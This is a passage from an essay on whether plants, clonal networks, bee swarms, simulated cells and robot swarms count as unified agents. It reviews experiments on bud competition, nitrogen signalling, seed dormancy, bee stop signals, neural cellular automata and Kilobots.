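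No single programme runs in all parts of a plant at once, so the objection also rules out the argument that a shared programme makes the plant one agent. Davis and colleagues point out that no central system keeps a plant's cells in step, and that even the internal day-night clock runs at different speeds in different cells of a seedling.

### How buds compete

Gardeners pinch out the tip of a plant to make it bushy, because a growing tip keeps the buds below it dormant. In the 1930s Kenneth Thimann and Folke Skoog cut the tips off broad beans and put auxin, a plant hormone, on the stumps. The buds stayed dormant, as if the tips were still there. Later work showed that auxin from the tip hardly enters the buds, so its effect on them has to be indirect. A leading explanation, which draws on the botanist Tsvi Sachs's studies of how veins form, is that buds compete to export auxin:

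1. Young leaves at an active tip make auxin, and the stem carries it down towards the roots. Each cell passes it on through carrier proteins, most of which sit at the cell's lower end.
2. A bud has to export auxin into the stem to keep growing. The flow improves its own route, because cells that carry auxin move more carriers to the side where it leaves. Eventually some of these cells turn into veins.
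3. If the stem already carries plenty of auxin from the tip, little can drain out of the bud. Its route never develops, and it stays dormant.
4. If the plant loses its tip, the auxin in the stem falls and the buds begin to export. A bud that establishes a strong flow early fills the stem with auxin and holds the others back.

Each bud responds only to the state of the stem beside it, but the stem's state depends on what all the other buds and tips are doing.

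This explanation is incomplete. In 2014 Michael Mason and colleagues reported that after pea plants lost their tips, buds began to grow up to 24 hours before the auxin level in the adjacent stem changed. Sugar reached the buds much sooner. Auxin export may therefore matter more for which buds keep growing than for which ones start.

In the 1980s, Ariel Novoplansky, Dan Cohen and Sachs studied how this competition between shoots affects a plant. A pea seedling that loses its main shoot can grow two similar shoots from the buds at its base, and they gave the two shoots different amounts of light. A shaded shoot did much worse if the other was in the light than if both were in the shade. The same thing happens in woods, where a tree with its crown in the sun tends to lose its shaded lower branches, while a sapling entirely in shade keeps many of its lower branches.

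The shaded shoot received the same light in both cases, and only the other shoot's light differed. So the shoots were doing more than following the same rule separately. The result also makes sense for the plant, because a shaded shoot is worth keeping only if the plant has no shoot in the sun.

Yilmaz and Dupré (2025) argue in *Plant Individuality* that interactions like these may look competitive but depend on the priorities of the whole plant. For example, when the soil is short of a mineral, more sugar goes to the roots and less to new leaves. The pea experiment can be explained without whole-plant priorities. Each shoot exports as much auxin and draws as much water and minerals as it can, and the better-lit one gets more without any part of the plant having to rank the shoots. Oborny treats competition between parts as real, and as one way a plant supports its more promising branches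 and abandons the rest.

Shoots that compete in this way share the same genes, so if the winner sets more seed, it also passes on more copies of the loser's genes. Their competition therefore isn't an evolutionary conflict of interest.

### Firn's objection

Richard Firn, a plant biologist, argued in 2004 that people who describe the behaviour of a plant have usually observed the behaviour of one of its organs. He was answering Anthony Trewavas, who had written the year before that plants are intelligent. A root bends downwards and a shoot bends upwards, each with little help from the rest of the plant. A piece of stem cut from a seedling and laid on its side will still turn upwards. If the individual organs produce these responses, the whole plant is the wrong thing to call intelligent, and presumably the wrong thing to call an agent.

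Trewavas replied that the organs influence one another and that natural selection acts on the whole plant. His point about selection does little to show that the plant acts as a unified agent, since selection can also match the responses of parts that have no contact with one another.

The point about mutual influence is better, but some kinds of influence are compatible with Firn's view. When two houses share a water main, running a bath in one lowers the pressure in the other, but this doesn't make the houses a single agent. The two pea shoots may likewise be drawing on a common supply. Firn would find it harder to explain an organ that changed its behavior because another organ was in need, when its own surroundings and supplies hadn't changed.

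### Roots that respond to other roots' hunger

Plants take in nitrogen mainly as nitrate, which is unevenly spread in most soils. When one side of a root system runs out, the other side takes up more, even though the soil around it has not changed. *Perception of root-derived peptides by shoot LRR-RKs mediates systemic N-demand signaling* (Tabata et al., 2014) describes the first half of the mechanism in thale cress (*Arabidopsis thaliana*), a small weed widely used in laboratories. Rootlets short of nitrogen release peptides, which are short chains of amino acids, and these travel up to the shoot, where two receptors detect them. Plants that lacked this pathway grew poorly and showed signs of nitrogen shortage.

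In *Shoot-to-root mobile polypeptides involved in systemic regulation of nitrogen acquisition*, Ohkubo, Tanaka and colleagues (2017) looked for the signal that the shoot must send back to the roots. They cut the main root of week-old seedlings just below its first two side roots, which then grew into two main roots. They put each plant in a dish with two compartments, one root in each. For 24 hours, one compartment had no nitrogen and the other had plenty of nitrate.

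When the peptides from nitrate-starved roots reach the leaves, the leaf veins make two small proteins called CEPD1 and CEPD2. In normal seedlings, the well-supplied root increased the activity of a gene for a protein that takes up nitrate, but in mutants that couldn't make CEPD1 and CEPD2, it didn't.

Grafting showed that the proteins travel from shoot to root. Ohkubo and colleagues gave some plants a gene for a version of CEPD1 that glows under the microscope. When they grafted a shoot with this gene onto a root without it, the glow appeared in the root. In the reverse graft, the root stayed dark because roots don't make the protein.

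The shoot apparently sends the same CEPD1 signal to both sides, since the glow was about equally strong in each even though only one had nitrate. The difference arises in the roots. In plants that constantly made too much CEPD1, the uptake gene still became more active only where there was nitrate, and it did so on both sides when both had nitrate. Each root seems to follow a rule like "if the signal from the shoot is strong and there is nitrate here, make more of the uptake protein". In the notation f(e, m), e is the nitrate around the root and m is the signal from the shoot.

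Firn's objection doesn't cover this kind of case well, because the well-supplied root responds to a shortage that it doesn't have. Even if we say that the root is what acts, and that it merely has better information than Firn supposed, its action makes little sense without the rest of the plant, since a root with plenty of nitrate doesn't need more for itself.

The measurements are limited because they come from three replicates of very young plants on sugared jelly and record a gene's activity rather than the root's nitrate uptake. Growth also provides some evidence. According to *Modeling of Root Nitrate Responses Suggests Preferential Foraging Arises From the Integration*, side roots in the rich half of a divided root system grow longer than those of a plant with plenty of nitrate on both sides. Split-root work on iron supports the same conclusion. *Systemic Regulation of Iron Acquisition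 by Arabidopsis* describes how a shortage in one part of the root system increases the activity of iron-uptake genes in a distant part that has enough, and it attributes this to a different family of peptides.

*Shoot-to-root mobile CEPD-like 2 integrates shoot nitrogen status* describes a third protein of the same kind, which leaf veins make when the shoot itself is short of nitrogen. The signals that reach the roots therefore reflect the needs of the leaves as well as those of other roots. A 2025 review, *The crosstalk between nitrate signaling and other signaling molecules in Arabidopsis thaliana*, treats the three proteins as working together.

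### Alarm signals after a wound

In the nitrogen response, CEPD1 and CEPD2 begin to rise about two hours after the peptide reaches the plant and level off after 12 to 24 hours. Responses to injury are much faster.

Toyota, Spencer and colleagues (2018), in *Glutamate triggers long-distance, calcium-based plant defense signaling*, used thale cress that glows more brightly where calcium rises inside its cells. When a caterpillar chewed a leaf, or an experimenter cut it, a wave of calcium spread from the wound to other leaves at about a millimetre a second. Glutamate, which also carries signals between nerve cells in animals, leaks from the damaged cells and opens channels that let calcium in. The long-distance wave depended on these channels. Distant, undamaged leaves then began to defend themselves. The whole process takes "only minutes", according to the University of Missouri's *Plants capable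 of rapid, long-distance defensive signaling to warn leaves of danger*.

A commentary published alongside the research, *Nervous system-like signaling in plant defense*, called the parallel with animals intriguing, but later work makes it look weaker. *Diffusion and bulk flow of amino acids mediate calcium waves in plants* found that the plant's veins carry amino acids such as glutamate away from the wound, and calcium rises wherever they pass. The calcium wave therefore partly reflects the movement of these chemicals, and it probably doesn't relay itself from cell to cell as a nerve impulse does. The same researchers observed that calcium waves alone can't start all the distant defences.

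### Can plants integrate local signals?

Arnellos and Moreno wrote that plants have no signals that can integrate what happens at separate sites. If integrating means combining information from several places in a way that changes what happens at each of them, the nitrogen experiments show that plants do have such signals. Shortages in different roots and in the leaves all affect the signal that the leaf veins send down, and each root combines that signal with its own local conditions.

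The wound experiments are weaker evidence against the claim, even though the signal is more dramatic. A signal that spreads from one leaf to the others shows that distant parts of the plant communicate, but not that anything combines information from several places.

The nitrogen system meets at least one of Arnellos and Moreno's other requirements for a regulatory centre, that the controlling signals be independent enough of the basic processes to vary without disrupting them. When Ohkubo and colleagues artificially raised CEPD1 in plants that weren't short of nitrogen, roots with nitrate responded as if there were a shortage elsewhere. The signal can evidently vary separately from the shortage that normally causes it. It is also fairly specific, since it affected one nitrate-uptake gene but left several other nitrogen-use genes unchanged.

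They could fairly reply that this isn't yet the selection that a nerve net achieves. Suppose a plant has ten roots, each with or without nitrate around it. The nitrate can be arranged in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways, and a single signal to all ten roots produces the right response to each arrangement. That is a wide range for such a simple signal, but the soil determines which roots respond. A jellyfish can contract its muscles in one pattern to feed and in another to escape, even if the water around each muscle is the same. The nitrogen system can only turn one response up or down in the roots that are able to make it.

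The system that regulates nitrate uptake is also an unlikely centre for the whole plant because its role is narrow. Besides nitrate uptake, it regulates the growth of side roots, according to the 2025 review *Nitrogen-Driven Orchestration of Lateral Root Development*. Iron and wounds have their own long-distance signals. Yilmaz and Dupré say that a plant's body has no centre of coordination and that its hormones form a network of interacting pathways, which is close to what Bich and Bechtel call a heterarchy. Thale cress therefore seems to have several controllers that each reach the whole body, but no specialised subsystem that coordinates them all.

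### A decision centre in a seed

Some individual decisions in a plant have a local centre. A seed has to germinate at a suitable time, and it can't go back once it has started. *Temperature variability is integrated by a spatially embedded decision-making center* (Topham, Taylor and colleagues, 2017) traced this decision in thale cress to a small group of cells in the embryo's root tip.

The hormone abscisic acid keeps the seed dormant, and another hormone, gibberellin, makes it germinate. Each affects how fast the seed makes or breaks down the hormones. The model that Topham and colleagues built from these effects has two stable states, one with a lot of abscisic acid and little gibberellin, and the other with the reverse. A seed in the first state stays there until something pushes it past a threshold.

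To find where this happens, they used seeds with marker genes that stain the cells where the hormones' machinery is active. Most of the stain was in the root tip. Cells responded to abscisic acid mainly in the tip's outer layers and to gibberellin mainly in its core. So even this local centre has two parts, which influence each other through hormones that move between them.

Topham and colleagues then gave dormant seeds either continuous cold at 4 °C or cold interrupted by periods at 22 °C, and counted how many had germinated after 16 days. For the same total time in the cold, more seeds germinated when the cold was interrupted. In the wild, soil temperature varies most near the surface, where a small seed needs to be for its shoot to reach the light.

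In a version of the model that put everything in a single cell, continuous cold worked better than interrupted cold, the opposite of the experimental result. In a version with four connected regions, only interrupted cold could end dormancy, and only if hormones moved readily between the regions. The model therefore predicted that seeds with faster hormone transport would respond more strongly to temperature fluctuations, and seeds engineered to make extra amounts of a protein that transports both hormones did.

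This is good evidence that movement between cells matters, but weaker evidence for a decision centre. Topham and colleagues located the machinery without removing or disabling the cells that contain it. They also found all the same components in the tissue around the embryo, and that tissue influences the decision too. Their test of faster transport used only one engineered line.

The centre doesn't go on to direct the grown plant. Flowering is another irreversible change, and it too depends on cold, at least in some kinds of thale cress. However, *Temperature sensing is distributed throughout the regulatory network* didn't trace cold sensing to particular points in the network of genes involved. Davis and colleagues add that no single cell in a shoot tip can decide that the tip will flower, and that how the cells reach agreement remains unclear.

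### Buds that time their own spring

*Variable temperature processing by plasmodesmata regulates robust bud dormancy release* (Pandey, Moraes and colleagues, January 2026) reports how the dormant buds of hybrid aspen respond to constant and interrupted cold. The researchers kept young trees in short days for 11 weeks, until the buds were dormant. Some trees then had four weeks (672 hours) of constant cold at 4 °C. Others had 20 hours of cold and four hours at 20 °C each day, until they had also had 672 hours of cold.

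When the trees returned to warmth and long days, all the buds that had been kept in constant cold opened, and none of the others did. Each group had only about a dozen trees, but a difference between all and none is hard to attribute to chance. Warm interruptions kept the buds dormant, whereas they had helped the seeds germinate. A bud that opened on a warm afternoon in December would be opening too early.

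The cells in a bud communicate through tiny channels in their walls. In a dormant bud, a carbohydrate called callose blocks many of these channels. Constant cold reduced the callose, but interrupted cold didn't. In mutant trees whose channels always stay open, buds opened even after interrupted cold. The cold acts partly through a protein called FT1, and when researchers made trees produce it artificially, dormant buds opened without any cold.

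The researchers also grafted shoots that couldn't make FT1 onto roots that made too much of it. The buds still failed to open, which suggests that a dormant bud can't get the FT1 it lacks from the rest of the tree. The blocked channels may be the reason, though the grafts don't establish this.

On this evidence, when a tree's buds all open in the same week, much of the synchrony could come from similar buds having been through the same winter, even if the tree looks as if it has made a decision. Two severed pieces of clover could likewise respond in the same way to a cloudy week. Pandey and colleagues also found that buds vary in when they open, and that fluctuating temperatures increase the variation. They suggest that the variation spreads the risk of a late frost. A bud may therefore be more of a separate unit in January than in June, when it has become a leafy shoot that competes with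 others through a shared stem.

### Cutting the links in a clone

Much of the best evidence for whole-plant signals comes from thale cress, a weed that grows from one seed, flowers and dies. Yilmaz and Dupré remark that the number of these plants in a patch is unambiguous. White clover plants are harder to count because each rooted unit might be considered a plant, and researchers know less about what passes between the units.

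The usual test is to cut the stolon between two units and compare them with a pair that is still connected. In a paper first published in 2012, Yao-Bin Song and colleagues combined the results of 84 such studies on clonal integration, covering 57 kinds of plant. On average, units in poor conditions did better when connected to others, and the units that supplied them did no worse, so connected clones did better overall.

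These experiments show that units support each other, but a cut stops water, sugar and signals at once, and it also wounds the plant. If a shaded unit withers after the cut, it may only have lost its supply of sugar. Depending on other units for sugar doesn't mean that it had been acting with them as a single agent.

To detect signals between units, one needs a response that shared food and water wouldn't explain. Sara Gómez and colleagues found one in white clover and described its timing in 2010. They let caterpillars feed on one unit and then tested the leaves of its undamaged neighbours. These leaves became less palatable between 38 and 51 hours after the attack began and stayed that way for at least 28 days. The response is much slower than the alarm in thale cress, but the signal passes between units that could each live alone.

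Early evidence also suggests that the nitrogen signal crosses between such units. *Regulation of ammonium acquisition and use in Oryza longistaminata ramets* studied an African wild rice that spreads by underground stems. When researchers applied a synthetic version of the hunger peptide, genes for taking up ammonium, another form of nitrogen, became more active in the roots on both sides of the connecting stem. Because they applied the peptide rather than withholding nitrogen, this points to a signal rather than a shared supply. However, they found no shoot proteins that behaved as CEPD1 and CEPD2 do in thale cress, so the rest of the loop in rice is uncertain.

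### How the count changes when links die

A genet, which is everything that grew from one fertilised egg, can be enormous. Oborny mentions a quaking aspen that covers about 81 hectares and is estimated to be more than 10,000 years old. It consists of many ramets, the units that can live on their own. In white clover, a ramet can be one length of stem with its leaf, bud and roots. In other species, such as the aster *Aster lanceolatus*, it is a whole branch or system of branches.

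Oborny adds a level between these two, the fragment, which is a group of ramets that are still connected. How large fragments get depends on how long the links last compared with the ramets. In species called integrators, the links last, so ramets usually separate only after an injury. In splitters, the links often die while the ramets live on, sometimes as a normal part of development. The environment also affects splitting, and beach strawberries (*Fragaria chiloensis*) from grassland split more than those from woodland.

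Oborny proposes studying such plants as networks, with ramets as the nodes and stolons or underground stems as the links. Most experiments involve only two or a few connected ramets over a short time, and a model could help extend their results to a clone with hundreds. The network also shows how far an influence has to travel. In a row of forty ramets, a signal has to cross 39 links to get from one end to the other, but if 39 of the ramets are each linked directly to one in the middle, it never has to cross more than two.

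A plant's network normally has no loops, because each new ramet grows from an existing one. The number of fragments is therefore n − L, where n is the number of living ramets and L is the number of living links. A connected clover with forty ramets has 39 links, so it is one fragment. If one link dies, there are two fragments, but still forty ramets and one genet. If a ramet with k links dies, its links die too, and the number of fragments changes by k − 1. Losing a ramet at the end of a row therefore leaves the number unchanged, while losing the middle ramet of the star-shaped clone leaves 39 fragments.

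Integrators and splitters can then differ greatly in how many fragments they form. If all forty ramets survive a season and each link has a 95 per cent chance of surviving too, the expected number of fragments at the end is 1 + 39 × 0.05, or about three. If each link has only a 40 per cent chance, the expected number is 1 + 39 × 0.6, or about 24, although there is still one genet in both cases.

Fragments are a better starting point for counting agents than genets or ramets, because signals inside the plant can't cross a dead link. But transport through a live link may be weak or mostly one-way. Oborny notes that in many species, transport towards the tips differs in strength from transport away from them. A fragment of ten ramets might therefore act as one agent or as several attached agents.

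Signals can also leave the plant. Fungi that live on roots may connect separate fragments or separate plants, which would add loops to the network. Yilmaz and Dupré consider whether a whole forest joined by fungi could be an individual, and say that the case for this would be weaker to the extent that signals coordinate the forest less strongly than they coordinate a single plant. Researchers disagree about how much fungi carry between trees in forests. In 2023 Justine Karst and colleagues argued that researchers had often overstated the evidence.

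Yilmaz and Dupré conclude that there are several legitimate ways to count plant individuals, depending on what one wants to study. Each count must follow a real boundary in how the plant works. For agents, the relevant boundary is how far a change in one part affects what other parts do, and this may differ between activities. In white clover, a caterpillar's attack on one unit changes the leaves of neighbouring units, while the stolons seem to respond mainly to local light. A connected clover plant might therefore be one agent when defending itself and several when looking for light.

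## Experiments on bee swarms, robots and simulated cells

Honeybees in a swarm communicate visibly, unlike the parts of a clover, where most of what passes between them can't be seen without special equipment. A researcher can mark one bee with paint and watch what she does to the others.

In spring, several thousand worker bees leave their hive with their mother queen to start a new colony. They cluster nearby for a few days while several hundred of the oldest bees, the scouts, look for a hollow to live in. A scout that finds a good one returns to the cluster and performs a waggle dance that indicates the site's direction and distance. Other scouts inspect the site themselves, and some return and dance for it too. Scouts dance longer for better sites, so these gain recruits faster. Once enough scouts have gathered at one site (a quorum), they go back and make a piping sound that prompts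 the other bees to warm up for flight, and soon the whole swarm leaves. The queen takes no part in the choice, and no bee needs to have seen more than one site.

If two sites were equally good and support for both grew at the same rate, the swarm might never leave, or it might take off with its scouts guiding it toward different sites.

### Head-butts

Foraging bees use a stop signal to discourage dances for dangerous food sources. The sender butts her head against the dancer and vibrates for about 150 milliseconds. Seeley, Visscher and colleagues (2012), in *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition*, found that scouts use this signal too. In close-up recordings of 40 dancing scouts, 23 received a total of 109 stop signals. A single signal rarely had an immediate effect, but the effects accumulated, and the dancers stopped on average 36 seconds after the signals began.

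To check that the signals caused the stopping, the researchers looked at the timing of 525 signals during 109 dances on three other swarms. The signals were concentrated near the ends of dances, and even in long dances the final part had far more than its share. This suggests that the pattern didn't arise simply because dances attract more signals the longer they last, since long dances would then have attracted many signals by the halfway point.

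For the main experiment, Seeley and colleagues took two swarms, one at a time, to an island with no natural nest holes and offered each swarm two identical boxes. They marked scouts at one box with pink paint and scouts at the other with yellow, then recorded which scouts gave stop signals to which dancers. While the swarms were choosing, dancers received 213 signals from scouts marked at the other box and only 24 from scouts marked at their own. After the choice, when the piping had begun, the bias disappeared, and dancers received 185 signals from the other side and 210 from their own, roughly in proportion to the numbers of marked scouts. The researchers think that stopping all the dancers at this stage helps get the scouts back on the cluster for the flight.

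Two more swarms were offered only one box. While they were deciding, 26 per cent of their dancers received stop signals, compared with 66 per cent when there were two boxes. The signals therefore seem to be largely a response to a rival site.

Two swarms is a small sample, and the 213 signals may have come from as few as 46 bees. The researchers also don't know how a scout recognises a dance for the other box. She may read the location from the dance or smell where the dancer has been. The paint probably isn't the cue, because scouts in the earlier recordings stopped unpainted dancers.

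### How mutual stopping breaks a tie

When scouts for two sites stop each other's dances, the larger group's lead can grow, even if it began by luck, and even though both groups lose the same number of dancers. Suppose 60 scouts are dancing for one site and 40 for the other. Each stop requires a meeting between scouts from opposite groups, so if both groups signal equally readily, they lose equal numbers, say 12 each. That is a fifth of the larger group but three tenths of the smaller, and it leaves 48 and 28. If the 24 silenced bees then follow whichever dances they come across, about 15 join the larger group and 9 the smaller, which brings the totals to 63 and 37.

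Scouts that find a site by themselves work against this, because they are equally likely to find either site and so pull the numbers back towards a tie. A simple model includes both effects. Let a and b be the proportions of scouts committed to two equal sites, and u the proportion still uncommitted. Then

da/dt = γu + ρau − αa − σab

db/dt = γu + ρbu − αb − σab

where γ is the rate at which scouts find a site by themselves, ρ the rate at which dancers recruit them, α the rate at which they give up unprompted, and σ the rate at which stop signals from the other group make them give up. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

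d(a − b)/dt = (ρu − α)(a − b).

The stop signals no longer appear in the equation, but they still affect the result by keeping more scouts uncommitted. In a deadlock where a = b = x, neither group is growing, so ρu − α = σx − γu/x. A small lead grows only if this quantity is positive, which requires σx² > γu. Each group must therefore lose dancers to stop signals faster than it gains them through independent discovery. With no stop signals, σ is zero and the tie is stable. If scouts stopped dancers from both groups indiscriminately, each group would lose the same share of its dancers, and any small lead would shrink however many signals the scouts sent.

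Seeley and colleagues got the same results from equations based on the behaviour they had observed. Their model swarm stays deadlocked between equal sites if the rate of stop signals is below a critical value, and settles on one of them at random if the rate is above it. If one site is sufficiently better, the swarm settles on it.

The deadlock result comes from the equations. The researchers didn't test it by blocking stop signals in a real swarm, and real swarms may have other ways to break a tie. But the model does show how identical parts can reach a single choice. It is a more elaborate version of the example in which two buds toss private coins.

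### Where a swarm differs from a brain

In a well-known model of how primate brains make simple choices, separate populations of neurons accumulate evidence for each option. Their activity fades without new evidence, each population inhibits the others, and the first to reach a threshold wins. Seeley and colleagues point out that scout bees do much the same, using waggle dances to build support and head-butts to inhibit rivals. In Live Science's *Head Butts & Waggle Dances*, the biologist Iain Couzin, who was not involved, agreed that a process very important in human decisions is similarly important in honeybee decisions. *Hive Minded* makes a similar comparison for foraging. It reports that the bees that sent stop signals after a change in food quality probably did not individually know about the change. A bee, like a neuron, can apparently contribute to a group's response without having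 the information that justifies it.

However, the comparison is with a model of one kind of choice, and a brain does much more than that. The parts also differ greatly, because a scout inspects the site herself and can feed, navigate and escape from danger alone, at least for a while, whereas a neuron can't leave the brain to check the evidence. On the self-maintenance account, the scout has a good claim to be an agent and the neuron does not. This difference matters because, for Arnellos and Moreno, the question of whether the whole acts arises only when its parts are agents that might have acted instead. The similarity to a brain therefore shows that a swarm can choose as an agent does, but it doesn't show that the swarm is one agent.

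The flight that follows is better evidence. Thousands of bees that have seen neither box fly together to one of them because of what a few scouts found there. The move also benefits the whole colony, which would soon die without a home. The flight looks much more like an integrated action than the creeping of a *Myxococcus* swarm does.

A bee swarm is a poor counterexample to the view that an integrated agent needs a regulatory centre. No bee is in charge, but a few hundred scouts form a specialised subsystem that chooses for several thousand others. The scouts gather information, compare the options through their dances and set the whole swarm moving.

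### Simulated cells that regrow a picture

Researchers know exactly what programme the parts of a built system share. Simulated cells follow a written list of instructions, which has no equivalent in a plant, and researchers can run the simulation as often as they like.

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that repeatedly update their states based on the states of neighboring cells. Programmers usually choose the update rule and see what it produces. In *Differentiable Model of Morphogenesis*, Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues (2020) instead chose a small picture, such as a lizard, and trained a neural network to be a rule that would produce it from a single cell.

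Each cell stores 16 numbers. Three give its colour. A fourth determines whether it is alive. If this number is not above 0.1 in the cell or any of its neighbours, the program resets all the cell's numbers to zero. The other twelve have no assigned meaning, but the cells can use them as a body uses chemical signals.

At each step, the rule takes in a cell's own 16 numbers and estimates how steeply each of them changes from left to right and from top to bottom in the three-by-three block around it. That makes 48 numbers. The network, which has about 8,000 adjustable parameters, converts them into changes to the cell's 16 numbers. If s is the cell's state, then

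new s = s + f(s, ∂s/∂x, ∂s/∂y).

Every cell uses the same f. During training, each cell has a 50% chance of updating at each step, so the cells don't have to update in sync. No cell stores its own position or a copy of the picture, and information can only spread between neighbours.

Training starts with one living cell. The computer runs the rule for a random number of steps, measures how much the result differs from the target picture, calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect that difference, and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. After many rounds, the rule grows the picture. At first, the computer compared the results with the target only within a limited period, so when the program kept running, some pictures died away and others kept growing.

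The researchers then kept a pool of 1,024 grids. In each round they took 32, replaced the worst with a fresh single cell, trained the rule on all 32, and put the results back. The rule now had to preserve a finished picture as well as grow a new one.

Next, they cut away half of some finished pictures, or a square from the middle. The lizard regrew well, although nobody had damaged it during training, while other patterns did less well. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), Mordvintsev's virtual butterflies also regrew without being deliberately bred to do so. The pool contained many half-formed pictures, and training the rule to complete them prepared it to repair damage. When the researchers also erased circles from some grids during training, the patterns recovered far more reliably, even from rectangular cuts.

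*Texture Regenerating and Grafting Using Genome-Driven Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) applies the method to textures and reports that repair becomes less reliable as the damaged area grows. *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* (2026) found that recovery is associated with more redundancy among the cells (information that several of them carry) and less synergy (information available only from several cells together). This is consistent with repair depending on cells carrying the same information, but the association doesn't establish what causes the recovery.

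*A New Kind of Network?* (2026) reviews other work in which cells that can store and pass on information grow several different shapes from the same seed without a global controller. Christensen's trade-off between reliability and variety may therefore be less severe for trained rules than for the simple rules he had in mind.

### A thousand robots with a picture

Michael Rubenstein, Alejandro Cornejo and Radhika Nagpal reported in 2014 that 1,024 small robots had arranged themselves into shapes on a table. Each robot, called a Kilobot, is about three centimetres wide and moves using vibrating motors. It communicates with others up to ten centimetres away by bouncing infrared light off the table. It can estimate how far away a sender is from the strength of the message, but it can't tell which direction the message came from.

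All the robots in the main group carried the same program and an image of the target shape. They started packed together, and a person placed four specially programmed seed robots beside them to mark where the shape should begin and which way it should face. The robots then formed it as follows:

1. The seeds sent out a number, which increased by one each time a robot passed it on, so every robot had a rough measure of its distance from the seeds.
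2. By comparing numbers with their neighbours, robots could detect that they were on the outer edge of the group. A random few at a time set off around the edge towards the seeds.
3. A robot that received the positions of at least three stationary robots, not all in one line, could calculate its own position from its distances to them. Later robots could then use it as a reference point.
4. Once inside the target shape, a robot kept moving until it was about to leave the shape again, or until it came up beside a stationary robot with the same number. It then stopped for good.

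The full swarm formed two shapes, each in about 12 hours and without human intervention. Some shapes came out slightly warped. Slow robots caused traffic jams, and occasionally a robot got stuck or pushed another out of place. A robot couldn't detect these faults alone, but changes in the distances to its neighbours revealed them, so the robots could correct many of them. When about 100 robots formed the same rectangle ten times, the accuracy was similar each time, although the robots packed together differently.

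In the Kavli Foundation's *A Self-Organizing Thousand-Robot Swarm*, Nagpal said that at some level one stops seeing the individuals and sees "the collective as an entity to itself". That impression is natural, but each Kilobot has a picture of the final shape, works out its own position and checks whether that position is inside the picture. The simulated cells are more interesting in this respect because none of them has such a picture. Their final form can also recover from large cuts, and the 2014 researchers left that kind of recovery as a problem for future robot swarms.

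### Robots with a temporary leader

Rules for a leaderless swarm are hard to design, because the designer has to program individual robots and hope that the right collective behaviour emerges. Zhu, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Self-organizing nervous systems for robot swarms*, therefore let robots form a temporary hierarchy. Each robot starts as the "brain" of a group of one. When two robots from different groups meet, they compare quality scores, and the one with the lower score becomes the other's "child", bringing its followers with it. Sensor data passes up the resulting tree to the brain robot, and instructions pass down. Robots communicate only with others nearby, and can weigh their instructions against local needs, such as avoiding an obstacle.

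The team tested the system with flying and wheeled robots on four kinds of mission. For each kind, they ran at least five trials with eight real robots and 50 simulated trials with up to 65 robots, and the robots completed every trial. One mission was to find the widest gap in a wall. A robot with information about both sides of a gap left its parent and raised its own score according to the gap's width. The others then regrouped around the robot that had found the widest gap, which became the new brain. The swarm always has a leader, and that role goes to the robot with the most useful information.

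If the lead robot, called the brain, failed, another automatically took over and the mission continued. In simulations where each of 65 robots had up to a two-in-three chance of failing, the remaining robots reorganised themselves every time. Group size was more of a problem. Groups of up to 125 robots always formed a hierarchy in the time allowed, but about a fifth of trials with 220 to 250 robots failed.

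Zhu and colleagues compared the robots' positions with a theoretical best case rather than with a swarm without a hierarchy, so these results don't show how much the hierarchy helped. Jamshidpey and Liu (2024), in *Multi-UAV Uniform Sweep Coverage in Unknown Environments*, made that comparison in simulation and found that drones that used the hierarchy to stay in a line while wandering at random covered an area faster and more evenly than drones using several leaderless methods. *Trade-offs of Dynamic Control Structure in Human-swarm Systems* (2024) found that a mixture of central and decentralised control can outperform either one alone on some tasks, such as environmental monitoring.

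More recent work adds two practical gains. *Online automatic code generation for robot swarms* (2025) describes how the brain robot can estimate the layout of the entire swarm, with a delay of at most n + 1 steps in a tree n levels deep. *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025) uses the hierarchy to find faulty robots centrally, which is useful because leaderless swarms cope better with a robot that fails completely than with one that partly works. For example, a robot with dead motors that keeps signalling can hold the others back. *Facultative Swarming* (2026) considers the reverse problem, in which a swarm starts with central control and must fall back on self-organisation when conditions demand it.

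These gains offer little support for Arnellos and Moreno. Engineers who wanted faster and more varied behaviour added a centre largely because people find leaderless rules hard to design. Evolution doesn't design rules that way, so the engineers' difficulty is weak evidence about what an animal or plant needs.

Temporary hierarchies make groups easy to count. Like connected clovers, they have no loops, so breaking any link turns one group into two, each with its own brain. In the search-and-rescue mission, a team split off, found a missing robot and rejoined the main group. If each group with a brain counts as an agent, the number of agents rose when the team left and fell when it rejoined.

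### Who supplied the goal?

The Kilobots and the simulated cells show that many parts can produce one organised result with no controller while they are running. They don't show that a common goal can arise from the parts, because in both cases someone supplied it. Rubenstein's team gave each robot the target picture. Mordvintsev's team trained the cells by comparing the whole grid with a target picture and adjusting the rule that every cell followed, so training acted as an overall controller in advance.

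One can therefore object that the unity belongs to the designer. A musical box plays a tune without a conductor, but nobody thinks the box decides what to play. Rubenstein himself drew a related contrast in National Geographic's *A swarm of a thousand cooperative self organising robots*. Fire ants that reach water form a bridge without anyone giving them an image of one, and he said that roboticists don't really understand how to achieve this.

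The objection is strong against anyone who cites these systems as evidence that local interactions create a shared purpose, but weaker as an argument that a designed system can't have a purpose of its own. Natural selection shaped the honeybee's stop signal, and few people think this makes the swarm's choice any less its own. A person can also acquire an ambition from her parents and pursue it without them.

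The consequences of a system's errors may matter more than the origin of its goal. A swarm that chooses a damp, draughty nest site may not survive the winter, whereas a crooked star formed by Kilobots is a failure only to the people who wanted a straight one. Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent to regulate itself by a norm of its own, which gives the swarm a much better claim to agency than the Kilobots. Dennett would ask only whether treating the system as rational helps to predict it. This hardly helps with the Kilobots, because their program and the picture they are given already explain where they will stop.

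### Is regrowing a picture pursuing a goal?

The lizard is a harder case because it returns to its form after damage. Researchers often describe this kind of behaviour in terms of goals. Mordvintsev and colleagues write that living cells remodel organs towards an "anatomical end-goal", and *On Growth and Form, and Function* (2026) cites simulation work on how goals scale up from single cells to whole anatomies.

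A marble in a bowl also returns to the bottom after a push. Mordvintsev and colleagues similarly describe the finished picture as an attractor, a state towards which the system tends from many others nearby. The lizard's return is more complicated, since replacing a missing head requires different changes from replacing a missing tail. But a marble also responds differently to different pushes, so this can't be what distinguishes the lizard from the marble.

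A system meets the unity condition if its responses fall under one goal without also falling under one mechanical rule. The lizard seems to fail because its behavior as a whole has a simple mechanical description: it tends to return to one picture. As with a float valve, saying that it wants to do this doesn't make its behavior easier to understand. The fact that every cell follows f isn't enough to show that the lizard fails, since an animal's neurons might all follow similar rules too, and the condition concerns how the whole behaves.

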